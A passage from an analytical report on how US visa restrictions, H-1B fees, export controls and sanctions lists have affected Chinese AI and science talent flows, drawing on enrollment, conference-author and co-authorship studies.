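Most of these students were not heading for research careers. Using a National Science Foundation survey of new PhDs, Zwetsloot and his co-authors estimated that only about 820 a year were starting doctorates, and that roughly three quarters of those affected would have taken master's degrees. The ban also left most of the supply of Chinese doctoral students untouched. In the same survey, 5,624 Chinese citizens earned American doctorates in 2017 after a first degree in China, and 546 of them, or 10 percent, came from the eleven universities. Reading the proclamation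 more broadly to include Tsinghua and Peking University, as some people wanted, would have stopped far more future AI researchers.

The available refusal figures are lower than CSET's range. Consular officers refused 1,964 visas to Chinese nationals under the proclamation in 2021, according to Forbes figures cited by The PIE News. The State Department had also revoked more than 1,000 visas in the four months after the ban began. But Zwetsloot and colleagues also counted students whom the ban stopped from applying, and they expected these to be many or most of the blocked students. Their estimate would be consistent with the refusals if the ban stopped another 1,000 to 3,000 people a year from applying, but nobody knows whether it stopped that many.

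The ban interrupted some students' degrees. The PIE News described a doctoral student who visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return, and had to continue her course remotely. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, told the outlet it understood that only a small number of graduate students were affected.

The proclamation applies only to F and J visas, so an American company could still hire a Beihang graduate on an H-1B. The ban therefore does more to keep such graduates out of university laboratories than out of companies, even though the laboratories publish most of their work and companies hold most of the unpublished knowledge about training large models.

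### Where discouraged students went instead

The best evidence on where students go when the United States becomes less welcoming covers the years just before the ban. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses public CVs from ORCID, a website where researchers list their education and jobs, to identify 129,223 people worldwide who started STEM doctorates between 2008 and 2019. It compares the 16 percent whom an algorithm classified as ethnically Chinese, based on their names, with everyone else.

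They estimated the effect with a difference-in-differences equation:

U = β₁C + β₂P + β₃(C × P) + controls

U is 1 if a student entered an American program and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the student was ethnically Chinese, and P is 1 if the doctorate began in 2016 or later. The controls are the year, the field and the country of the student's previous degree. The coefficient β₃ measures how much more the Chinese students' enrollment changed than other students' enrollment. A second data set, of 50,890 graduates of American institutions, allowed the same comparison for first jobs.

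| Outcome for ethnically Chinese students after 2016 | Change in percentage points | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a US doctoral program | −3.5 | −15% |
| Entered one in another English-speaking country | +2.2 | +13% |
| Stayed in the US for a first job after a US degree | −3.6 | −4% |
| Took that first job in another English-speaking country | +0.85 | +33% |

The two groups followed similar trends until 2016 and then diverged. Between 2015 and 2018, the Chinese students' rate of entering American programs fell five percentage points relative to the other students' rate. Flynn and colleagues roughly estimate that American programs lost about 5,760 doctoral students from China between 2016 and 2019, about a fifth of those who would have come if entries had stayed at their 2015 level.

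No rule barred these students. Flynn and colleagues date the change to 2016 because hostility toward China became prominent in Trump's first presidential campaign that year and federal investigations of Chinese scientists began to increase. Even ethnically Chinese students whose previous degree came from outside China became 2.3 points less likely to enter an American program, which is consistent with a chilling effect. Students who already had an American degree barely changed their behavior, perhaps because they knew the country firsthand. The largest fall, 5.8 points, was among students from universities in the top tenth of the rankings, who would have had the most offers from elsewhere.

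The students' destinations are evidence against both the critics' view and the third camp's. Other English-speaking countries gained 2.2 of the 3.5 points that the United States lost, or about 63 percent, and Flynn and colleagues found no rise in doctoral enrollment in China. Enrollment there should have risen if American hostility had been driving students into Chinese universities, or if better Chinese universities had been attracting them.

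The data behind that conclusion include only people who started a doctorate. This gap matters for AI because Chinese AI companies hire many people without doctorates. A computer science graduate who gave up on Stanford and joined ByteDance would not appear in the data, so some of the missing students could have gone to work in China without affecting its enrollment figures.

The results for graduates' first jobs fit the critics' argument better. Moves to English-speaking countries account for only about a quarter of the drop in the share of graduates who stayed (0.85 of 3.6 percentage points). The drop also came almost entirely from people with an earlier degree from China, who became 5.9 percentage points less likely to stay. Many of the graduates who left for other countries probably went home.

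The comparison group includes students from many countries, some of whom may also have avoided the United States after 2016. If they did, the true effect on Chinese students was larger than estimated. People who keep an ORCID page also publish more than the average graduate. The study covers all STEM fields, so it doesn't show whether AI students, who have unusually good job prospects in America, were easier or harder to discourage.

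### Researchers already in the country

Most AI researchers who had settled in the United States stayed. Of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 to 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who returned to China could plausibly be between 5 and 18 percent.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors and six were still in training. Many had moved from universities to companies since 2019, and more than half of those in industry worked for one of seven large technology companies, such as Google or Nvidia. This supports the idea that an AI researcher who finds university life uncomfortable can often move to a company and stay in the country.

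However, most of the visa rules did not apply to these researchers, and keeping researchers already in the country is different from attracting new ones.

A drop in arrivals can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, if 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States, and 20 leave and 120 arrive each year, the total grows by 100 a year. If a visa rule halved arrivals to 60, the total would still grow by 40 a year, and a study that followed only the original 1,000 would not detect the change. After ten years, the country would have 1,400 of these researchers instead of 2,000.

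Sheehan and Zhuang saw signs of this second kind of loss. Among researchers with a Chinese first degree who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019, 56 percent were studying or working at American institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones. By 2022 more researchers with this background were choosing to stay in China, and Sheehan and Zhuang warned that the United States would struggle to replace such researchers if they stopped coming.

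### Where leading AI researchers work now

The newest count, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), continues MacroPolo's studies of NeurIPS authors. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of the 25,677 people with papers at the 2025 conference from their first degree to their current employer.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
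| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors working in China | 57% | 69% |

Only about half of the shift toward China as a workplace depends on where Chinese graduates chose to work. In 2022, 46 percent of the conference's authors were Chinese-origin and 57 percent of those worked in China, so Chinese-origin authors working in China made up 26 percent of all authors. By 2025, 57 percent were Chinese-origin and 69 percent of those worked in China, which raised the figure to 39 percent. If Chinese graduates had been no more likely to work in China than in 2022, the figure would still have reached 32 percent, because China was training a larger share of the people who write these papers. American visa policy can have had little to do with that part of the increase.

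The other half comes from a rise in the share who stayed, from 57 to 69 percent, which visa limits could have contributed to. The study gives two likely reasons for the rise, jobs in China's booming AI industry and tighter American visa rules, but does not separate their effects. Ma told reporters that pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot was now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International.

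The timing suggests that the visa ban was not the main cause. The share of Chinese-origin authors based in China was 37 percent in 2019. It rose by 20 points in the three years to 2022 and by 12 points in the three years after that. The ban had little time to affect the first, larger rise, because a student turned away in autumn 2020 would have had less than two years to produce a paper for the 2022 conference. The 2019 figure comes from a sample of only 675 authors, but sampling error alone would not produce a 20-point change.

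The United States still attracts Chinese researchers. Among authors working there, the share with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, even as the country's share of all authors fell. According to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), Ma said the increase was contrary to expectations, given bilateral tensions and tighter immigration rules.

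#### The 30-to-1 ratio

The study's most widely repeated figure is that in 2025 there was one US-origin researcher working in China for every 30 Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States. This ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who returned home, but news coverage could lead readers to conclude that only about one in 30 does so. The Straits Times described the ratio as one person making "the opposite journey", and IANS wrote that only one researcher had moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America.

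The ratio does not measure how many researchers return to their country of origin. "Origin" means the country of the first degree, so a Tsinghua graduate who takes a doctorate at MIT and then joins Tencent is a Chinese-origin researcher working in China. The ratio leaves her out because it compares only Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with US-origin researchers in China. If there were 3,000 in the first group and 100 in the second, the ratio would be 30 to 1. If 600 of the 3,000, a fifth of the group, then returned to China, it would still be 24 to 1.

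The second group can also include people who aren't American. A student from Shanghai who took a bachelor's degree at Berkeley and went home to work would count as US-origin. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, so the exchange has become less one-sided. That could reflect fewer Chinese researchers in America, more American-educated researchers in China, or both.

The study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. The US gain seems to have built up over whole careers rather than in 2025 alone, because both figures closely match the number of authors working in each country minus the number who took their first degree there. For the United States, about 3,500 authors (34 percent of the sample) work in the country and about 1,340 (13 percent) took their first degree there, a difference of 2,160.

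#### Sampling and delay

Ma and Yang changed how they chose their sample. Earlier editions used a much smaller random sample of authors. Stan (2026) explained in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the new edition uses software to process the career histories researchers enter on OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions, and that people check the results. The new sample therefore covers the 40 percent of authors whose full histories could be traced. If researchers in China fill in their profiles more completely than those in America, some of the apparent shift would come from the new method.

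The starting point is uncertain as well. Sheehan and Zhuang, also writing for Carnegie, put the American share in 2022 at 42 percent rather than 46, which would make the American loss eight points rather than twelve. A separate count of the 2025 conference by The Economist found a similar trend. Half of the researchers had started out in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, and nearly 70 percent of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The two counts differ by about six points on the share of authors who began in China, so such figures are approximate, but the direction of change is clear.

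The larger problem is that many researchers in the 2025 data decided where to study or work several years earlier. They wrote their papers before the State Department paused interviews and began reading applicants' social media accounts. A student who failed to get a visa in autumn 2025 would probably have published her first conference paper in 2027 or later and looked for a permanent job around 2030. The data can therefore show some effects of the 2020 ban, but almost none yet of the measures of 2025 and 2026.

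By the time those effects appear, it may be harder to tell which government caused them. The News International reports that since 15 September 2026 China has restricted foreign travel for people who break its export-control rules. Future counts of Chinese researchers who stay home could include some whom China did not allow to leave.

### The newest visa figures

Visa statistics show the effects of policy sooner than conference papers do. The State Department issued 46 percent fewer F-1 student visas to Chinese applicants between May and August 2025 than in the same months of 2017. The Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026) reports this comparison by the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors lower immigration.

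F-1 visas for Indian applicants fell 60 percent. The measures aimed at China do not apply to them, so general causes, including the pause in interviews that May and June, must explain much of the decline. Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026) reported that the rejection rate for applicants worldwide was the highest in a decade. F-1 figures also include undergraduates, whom Proclamation 10043 exempts and who are years away from doing research.

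Refusals of Chinese applicants are harder to track. The Cato Institute found that the State Department had not disclosed F-1 visa refusal rates by nationality for 2023 or 2024. The worldwide rate was already 41 percent in 2024, according to Caixin (2025). Caixin also reported that the number of Chinese students in the United States had fallen by nearly 100,000 since 2020. The pandemic caused part of that fall, but Caixin reported that closer scrutiny was also discouraging applicants, especially in STEM.

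#### Work visas

Changes to the H-1B visa have altered who applies, but the clearest effects so far are outside AI research. When Trump extended the $100,000 fee in September 2026, he cited a 92 percent drop in registrations by outsourcing firms, according to WBAP's *H-1B Outsourcing Registrations Take A 92% Hit* (2026). Hindustan Times' *H-1B fee shock* (2026) named the Indian IT services companies Infosys and Tata among those with record declines. The Congressional Research Service also found a steep fall in applications from major technology companies, according to Prokerala's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). None of these figures separates AI researchers from other staff or Chinese applicants from the rest.

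The H-1B fee could still have mattered to people whom Proclamation 10043 barred from student visas. A Beihang graduate living in Beijing could not get a student visa for an American doctoral program, but a company could bring him in on an H-1B. The fee applied to such hires, so it made the main way around the proclamation much more expensive until the courts blocked the fee.

In February 2026 the government also replaced the random H-1B lottery with a selection that favors higher-paid and more skilled applicants. AI companies pay their researchers very well, so a new PhD with an offer from one should have a better chance of selection than before.

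Homeland Security's proposed fee would apply to researchers whom the 2025 fee mostly did not affect. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would require employers to pay $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit, including those for people with advanced degrees. A company hiring a Chinese student straight from a Stanford doctorate would therefore have to pay. Xinhua (2026) reports that universities, nonprofit research organizations and government laboratories would not have to pay for petitions that fall outside the limit.

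That is about five weeks' pay for a star researcher offered $1 million a year, but more than eight months' pay for someone offered $150,000 by a start-up, and some start-ups would hire someone else. Foreign graduates might then concentrate in universities and the richest companies, or leave the country. Bhattacharya (2026), in *US is losing immigrant tech talent due to H-1B visa uncertainty*, reported that technology workers were finding well-paid jobs in countries with more stable immigration laws. Flynn and colleagues found a similar pattern among students, although most of the workers Bhattacharya described are not AI researchers.

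### A break-even sum for barring students

Barring Chinese students from American doctoral programs could strengthen China even if the bar works exactly as intended, because although it stops some people from bringing skills home, it also stops others from leaving China. About 83 percent of Chinese graduates with recent American doctorates in science and engineering were still in the United States as of 2023, according to SCCEI, down from over 90 percent for those who graduated in the early 2000s. At the recent rate, of every 100 Chinese students barred, about 83 would have stayed in America and 17 would have gone home with American training.

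Now suppose that 30 of the barred students study in a third country and the other 70 stay in China. China then loses 17 American-trained returnees and gains 70 researchers trained at home. The bar lowers China's capability only if one returnee contributes more than about four times as much as one researcher trained at home (70/17).

If, of every 100 students, *s* would have stayed in the United States if admitted and *t* go to third countries when barred, the break-even value of a returnee is (100 − *t*) / (100 − *s*). The table shows how much this value varies.

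| Barred students who go to third countries | 60 would have stayed in the US | 83 would have stayed | 90 would have stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 7 |
| 63 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

The bottom row uses the share of lost American enrollments that reappeared in other English-speaking countries in Flynn and colleagues' data. The left-hand column is hypothetical, but it might describe graduates of defense universities if they go home more often than other Chinese students. If both assumptions hold, the break-even value is below one, so the bar would hurt China even if American training added nothing.

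A value of four seems high for a typical doctoral graduate, since the alternative is often a good doctorate from Tsinghua or Peking University. It is more believable for someone who has spent years training frontier models, but a visa officer cannot know which 22-year-old applicants will go on to do that. Returnees may also improve the work of colleagues who never left China, which would raise the returnees' value.

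The sum leaves out several things, and some of them could reverse the result.

The most important factor in favor of restrictions that the calculation omits is theft. If one of the 100 students would have stolen something worth as much to China as 50 home-trained researchers, the break-even value of an ordinary returnee would fall from about four home-trained researchers to 1.2. The calculation also omits knowledge that reaches China from the 83 who stay in America, through part-time posts or advice to former classmates. And it assumes that every researcher kept home adds equally to Chinese AI. If China has more able graduates than good research jobs or advanced chips, many of the 70 would only take places that others would have filled.

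The bar is less effective when students train in third countries and then return to China. If ten of the 30 students who went to Britain or Canada later took equivalent skills to China, the bar would have reduced the number of trained returnees by seven instead of 17, and each of those seven would have to be worth ten of the researchers kept home.

The calculation also counts only China's gains and losses. If the aim is to preserve an American lead, it should include the 83 researchers the United States loses. Counting each of them the same as a researcher kept in China raises the break-even value to nine (153/17). American departments would fill some of those places with other students, which would lower the figure by an amount that depends on how good the replacements were.

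These objections are weakest against a visa ban limited to scientists whom the Chinese military employs and sends abroad, because almost all of them were expected to return. If all 100 students would have returned, the break-even value is at most one, and refusing them visas slows China as long as American training has any value. The actual ban covers graduates of whole universities, most of whom have never worked for the military, and that breadth is much harder to justify on these grounds.

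## What export controls on people did

While visa rules govern who may enter the United States, export controls limit what an employer may show a foreign researcher after she arrives and, since October 2022, what kinds of work Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers. Most of the evidence on how these controls changed careers is anecdotal and comes from press reports or the researchers themselves. The larger studies measure papers and patents but do not track where people went.

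### Deemed exports and published research

Suppose a chip company in Texas hires a Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa. Before showing her an unpublished chip design, it must check whether sending that design to China would require a license. If it would, the company needs a license to show her the design in Texas. Without that license, she can still take the job but can't work on that project.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies its deemed export rule based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a company would treat an engineer from Shanghai who had become a Canadian citizen as Canadian. The rule exempts American citizens, green card holders and some people with protected status, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

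The rule also exempts fundamental research, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and on which researchers have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. A university laboratory that publishes its methods can therefore usually employ a Chinese doctoral student without a license. It would lose the exemption if it signed a contract that barred foreign participants or let a sponsor approve publications, according to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*. The exemption covers only information, so a professor cannot use it to ship equipment abroad. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* states that most of the university's research involves no deemed exports.

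The rule therefore mainly affects companies. It seems to give engineers little reason to leave, since those kept off one project can ask for another or wait for a green card. But an engineer who specializes in advanced chips may find only the restricted projects interesting, and a Chinese employer could offer her similar work without the license requirement. Nobody seems to have counted how many people have left for this reason.

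### Americans in Chinese chip companies

The October 2022 rule applied to U.S. citizens and green card holders, whom the deemed-export rule exempts, even if they lived in China. The rule required these "U.S. persons" to get a license only for specific activities that supported the development or production of certain advanced chips (BIS, 2022). The requirement took effect on 12 October, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2022).

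Many of the people the rule affected were returnees. Ann Cao of the South China Morning Post reported that several top executives at the targeted companies had worked in the American chip industry and become US citizens before returning to China. Gordon (2022) wrote in Fortune that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives and perhaps force them to choose between their citizenship and their jobs.

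Some American workers quit their jobs. In an analysis published in the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, the research firm IDTechEx described "mass withdrawals" that included senior managers. Staff had reportedly resigned one after another at several companies, including the memory-chip makers YMTC and ChangXin. The account is secondhand and gives no total.

If the account is right, the rule did what its supporters wanted by taking experienced people out of Chinese chip factories, whereas a visa ban can keep able people in China. When the government later revised the rule, an official said the aim was to "stem the transfer of technical knowhow," according to Export Compliance Daily. But the rule could only prevent further teaching, and those who resigned had already had time to teach their Chinese colleagues.

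The best-documented case of someone who chose China is Gerald Yin, the founder and chairman of Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. (AMEC), which makes machines for chip factories. Yin previously worked for the American equipment makers Lam Research and Applied Materials, according to *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington* (Zhang, 2025). AMEC listed him as American in its 2022 annual report and as Chinese in its 2024 report, according to *Yin Zhiyao, the founder of China Micro Semiconductor, renounced his American citizenship* (Yicai Global, 2025).

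An exchange filing on 8 January 2026 confirmed Yin's change of nationality. Caixin Global's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reported that Yin, who was 82, would sell 0.046 percent of AMEC to pay taxes connected with restoring his Chinese nationality. The filing gave a reason for the share sale but not for the change of nationality.

The timing suggests that the rule influenced Yin, since giving up his citizenship was one way to stop being a U.S. person. But other prominent scientists had done the same by about 2017, well before the rule. NextShark's *Acclaimed Chinese Scientists Renounce Their U.S. Citizenship And No One Knows Why* names two, the Nobel laureate Yang Chen-Ning and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who were both at Tsinghua. Yin was already running a Chinese company, so the rule did not send him to China and at most led him to give up his U.S. citizenship.

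These cases suggest that the rule separated people by how much they had invested in each country. An engineer working in Wuhan on a contract of a few years, with a house and children in California, had good reason to leave, while a founder with most of his wealth in a Chinese company had good reason to stay and change his nationality. If 40 of 50 Americans in Chinese chip companies left and the other ten became Chinese citizens, the companies would lose many skilled people, but the United States would lose most of its legal hold over the ten who stayed, who might be the most valuable of the 50.

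The rule may also discourage people from seeking a green card or citizenship. A Chinese chip engineer in California who thinks she might one day return to China now has a reason not to apply for a green card, because the rule would still apply to her if she took a job in Shanghai. This side effect is plausible, but there is no evidence of how common it is.

The 2022 provision concerns chipmaking, so it did not stop American citizens from training language models for a Chinese company. The limits on chip sales that came with it may have given the Chinese state another reason to spend money on talent.

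### The Entity List and Chinese universities

The Entity List can disrupt the work of students and researchers who have never left China. In May 2020 the Commerce Department listed two of the Seven Sons, Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University. According to Lew and Xue's *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software*, students there lost access to MATLAB, American engineering software for calculation and simulation, although some said they had open-source alternatives. The future of a joint education plan between Harbin Institute of Technology and the University of Arizona also became uncertain, according to a Nikkei report relayed in DesPardes' *US Blacklists ‘China’s MIT’*.

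The list has since grown to include leading civilian institutions. In May 2024 the department added the University of Science and Technology of China and several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to George Mason University's notice to researchers, *Additional Restrictions Placed on Universities in China* (2024). An American professor can still write a paper with a colleague at one of these places, because research meant for publication needs no license, but the professor needs one to send that colleague controlled software or equipment.

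Supporters of listing can cite training unrelated to published research. CSET's *US Tech Firms Must Stop Helping China’s Defense-Linked Organizations* found that many technology companies taught semiconductor subjects to faculty from the Seven Sons and Chinese military academies in 2018 and 2019. CSET called the listings "overdue, if imperfect", partly because earlier blacklisting had not always ended such ties.

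Listing may also have reduced joint research that the law still allowed. Lu and Xiao (2025), in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, examined more than 300,000 papers by researchers at the Seven Sons. Collaboration with American institutions grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell, while work with other Chinese institutions and with countries such as France and Russia kept growing. The pandemic alone does not easily explain this difference, because it also disrupted travel to France.

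But Lu and Xiao do not estimate how much of the fall the Entity List caused. They date the two Harbin listings to May 2019, a year too early, so the decline seems to have begun before those universities were added to the list. The China Initiative was already under way by then, and Proclamation 10043 followed within days of the actual listings. Any of the three could have deterred American co-authors. In *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) found that across all Chinese research, the share of papers with foreign co-authors fell less in computer science and engineering than in psychology or nursing, but did not try to isolate the effect of any policy.

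#### Listed companies

The strongest evidence on listing concerns companies. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, matched Chinese firms on the Entity List with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. They left out universities and research institutes, and used a difference-in-differences equation that simplifies to:

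log(patents) = β(listed × after listing) + controls

The controls include each firm's earlier patents and anything that affected its whole sector in a given year. The estimate of β was −0.104, which means that listing reduced a firm's yearly patent applications by about 9.9 percent (*e*^−0.104 ≈ 0.901). The fall was 14 percent when patents were weighted by how often others cited them.

The entire loss came from firms that had worked with American inventors before the listing. By one measure, the other listed firms filed more patents than before. Listed firms as a whole used fewer American inventors per patent afterward and more from advanced Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea.

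This finding supports the view that Chinese companies learn from working with Americans and do worse when that work ends. But firms with American co-inventors may also depend more on American chips and software, which listing made harder to buy, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of losing collaborators from the effect of losing technology. Firms that already held many patents suffered less, so the effect may shrink as Chinese companies improve.

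Other researchers found different results. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being listed significantly increased both patent applications and R&D spending. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in R&D spending. The mix of firms may explain part of the disagreement about patents, because a sample with few American-linked companies would include fewer of the firms that lost most in the World Bank study.

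None of these studies tracked whom the listed institutions hired. A company that lost its American co-inventors might have replaced them with Chinese engineers from California, the kind of displacement critics fear. It might equally have hired graduates in Shenzhen. Patent records of this sort cannot show which happened.

#### The Pentagon's list

A separate Pentagon list, the Section 1286 list, affects published research that export controls do not cover. In 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities to the list. Starting with fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon may not fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution, according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*. China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, counted 88 Chinese institutions among the 130 on the updated list. The Pentagon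 has also warned researchers that they could lose eligibility for federal money if they work with people at these institutions, according to the research firm Kharon.

Restrictions on Pentagon grants could affect researchers who have already returned to China. Lu Wuyuan, a protein chemist, left Maryland for Fudan, and a former American colleague could not now use a Pentagon grant to work with him. This limits what returnees can still learn from American laboratories, but it also makes them more dependent on Chinese colleagues and funding.

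### The NeurIPS dispute

Organizations sometimes restrict researchers more than the law requires, usually because they are unsure what the law requires. This happened in March 2026 at NeurIPS, the AI conference whose author lists supply much of the data on AI talent. The foundation that runs the conference is based in California and has to obey American sanctions law.

On 23 March the NeurIPS organizers published a handbook that barred submissions from sanctioned institutions. It linked to a Treasury Department search tool that covered more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). Read literally, the rule excluded researchers at Huawei, SenseTime and other large Chinese technology companies. Baptista reported for Reuters that the earlier policy had been narrower.

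The China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage from NeurIPS unless it changed the rule, and senior researchers resigned from conference roles, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, accused the organizers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026). CAST also withdrew funding from Chinese scientists who wanted to attend. Some researchers outside China objected too, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore who refused to review papers.

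NeurIPS reversed the rule on 27 March, four days after publishing it. The organizers apologized, blamed poor communication with their lawyers, and said they had meant to apply only a narrower sanctions list.

The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that CAST had not reversed its own decision and would not count papers at the 2026 conference when it assessed scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS said many of his peers would not submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also approached the organizers of Chinese AI conferences about making the conferences more competitive.

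The mistaken American rule lasted less than a week, but China's response gave researchers a longer-lasting reason to publish at home. Whether many did so is uncertain, because The Wire China relied on a few anonymous scientists. One was still undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in several countries.

The boycott could also distort the evidence on where AI researchers work. If researchers in China send fewer papers to NeurIPS in 2026, the next count like Ma and Yang's could show China's share of leading researchers falling even if nobody has moved.

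The Wire China also found American academics taking precautions that the rules did not require. A computer science professor at a leading public university said that everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". He limited his contact with colleagues in China even though he published all his research, and he said his department now found it very hard to attract applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. One professor's impression cannot establish why those applicants became harder to attract, but it is consistent with the wider fall in the American share of new Chinese researchers.

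### Anthropic's policy and a resignation

AI companies also have their own rules about China. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, extended its ban on customers in China to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services. The ban applies to any company in which owners in an unsupported region hold more than 50 percent, directly or indirectly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

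The policy applied to customers and placed no limits on Anthropic's own staff. But Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher at the company, objected to the phrase "adversarial nations like China" in the announcement. Yao, a physicist who had studied at Tsinghua and Stanford, resigned on 19 September after almost a year at Anthropic. A different Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent in the same month.

In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, published on his own website, Yao (2025) attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", though he believed most of his colleagues would also disagree with the description of China as an adversary. He called the other 60 percent "more complicated" and said it mostly involved internal information he could not disclose. He also wanted experience at more than one laboratory.

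On 29 September he joined Google DeepMind, and he was still there in June 2026, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026). His case is unusually good evidence that political language can help drive a researcher out of a company, because he gave the reason himself and said how much it mattered. It also shows why a resignation is a poor measure of displacement. Anthropic lost a researcher, but China did not gain one, because an American-owned competitor hired him. Someone with fewer offers might have had to look beyond American-owned companies.

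Such language may matter more to researchers who are already in China. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for DeepSeek's models, published a blog post about why he kept working on AI that might soon replace him. One reason, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), was that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Liu objected to concentrated power as well as to one company's attitude toward China. His post is a single anecdote, but an American laboratory trying to recruit him would have to overcome that distrust and match his pay.

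## How lost ties and returning scientists changed Chinese research

Supporters of the restrictions expect cutting ties with American scientists to weaken Chinese research. The years after 2018 provide a test, because some scientists in China had worked mainly with Americans and others mainly with Europeans. If American partners were hard to replace, the first group should have done worse than the second once Washington began discouraging joint work.

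### Chinese researchers who lost American co-authors

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, made this comparison using Scopus, a database of 78 million publications. They took researchers in China with Chinese names and scored how much each had relied on American co-authors from 2008 to 2012:

C = Σ (ω × σ)

Here ω is one paper's share of all the researcher's citations, σ is the share of that paper's authors who worked in the United States, and Σ means adding up ω × σ for all the researcher's papers. Suppose a chemist has two papers. The first earned 90 of her 100 citations, and one of its four authors worked in the United States. The second had no authors who worked there. Her score is 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225. The average score was 0.03.

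The exposed group is 23,662 researchers who scored in the top tenth for reliance on Americans and had no European co-authors. The comparison group is 17,858 researchers who scored in the top tenth for reliance on Europeans and had no American co-authors. Aghion and colleagues compared how the two groups' work changed after 2018 using difference-in-differences, allowing trends to differ by field and career stage. They refer to the event they study as the China Initiative, but their estimate covers everything that discouraged joint work from 2018 on, including the NIH inquiries.

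| Yearly outcome per exposed researcher | Average before | Estimated effect | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3.06 | −0.07 | −2% |
| Papers in the top 5% of journals | 0.18 | −0.016 | −9% |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | 0.043 | −0.006 | −14% |
| Citations | 63.6 | −3.9 | −6% |

The exposed researchers therefore published almost as much as before, but their work had less impact, probably because they replaced the Americans with weaker partners. They became less likely to publish with a new American co-author but no less likely to find a new co-author overall, and the average standing of their co-authors fell. They also kept American partners of more than five years, which suggests that the restrictions did more to prevent new partnerships than to end old ones.

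Researchers who had been cited most before 2013 lost the most. Their citations fell by about 13 percent among the top third, compared with 6 percent among the middle third. Losses were also larger in fields that Americans dominated, where there were few good partners elsewhere. Researchers whose American partners had usually been last authors, and so probably laboratory heads, published 23 percent fewer papers in top journals, while those whose American partners had played supporting roles had no measurable loss.

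The 6 and 23 percent figures are less reliable than they look because the two groups' citations were already diverging before 2018, as were the top-journal papers of those who relied on American laboratory heads. But when Aghion and colleagues divided citations by the average for papers of the same year, the earlier divergence disappeared and a fall of about 5 percent remained.

The 9 percent fall in top-journal papers passes the same check but depends on how journals are ranked. The fall shrinks to about 2 percent, and could be due to chance, if Scopus's ranking is used instead of the one Aghion and colleagues built. It is about 5 percent if their ranking is widened to the top tenth of journals. Top-journal papers probably did fall, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

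#### A smaller estimate

*Influence of political tensions on scientific productivity, citation impact, and knowledge combinations* (Li and Wang, 2024) also found that Chinese scientists with American partners published less and were cited less. The declines were larger at prestigious Chinese institutions and among people with posts in both countries. These scientists' papers also became less novel and drew on fewer disciplines.

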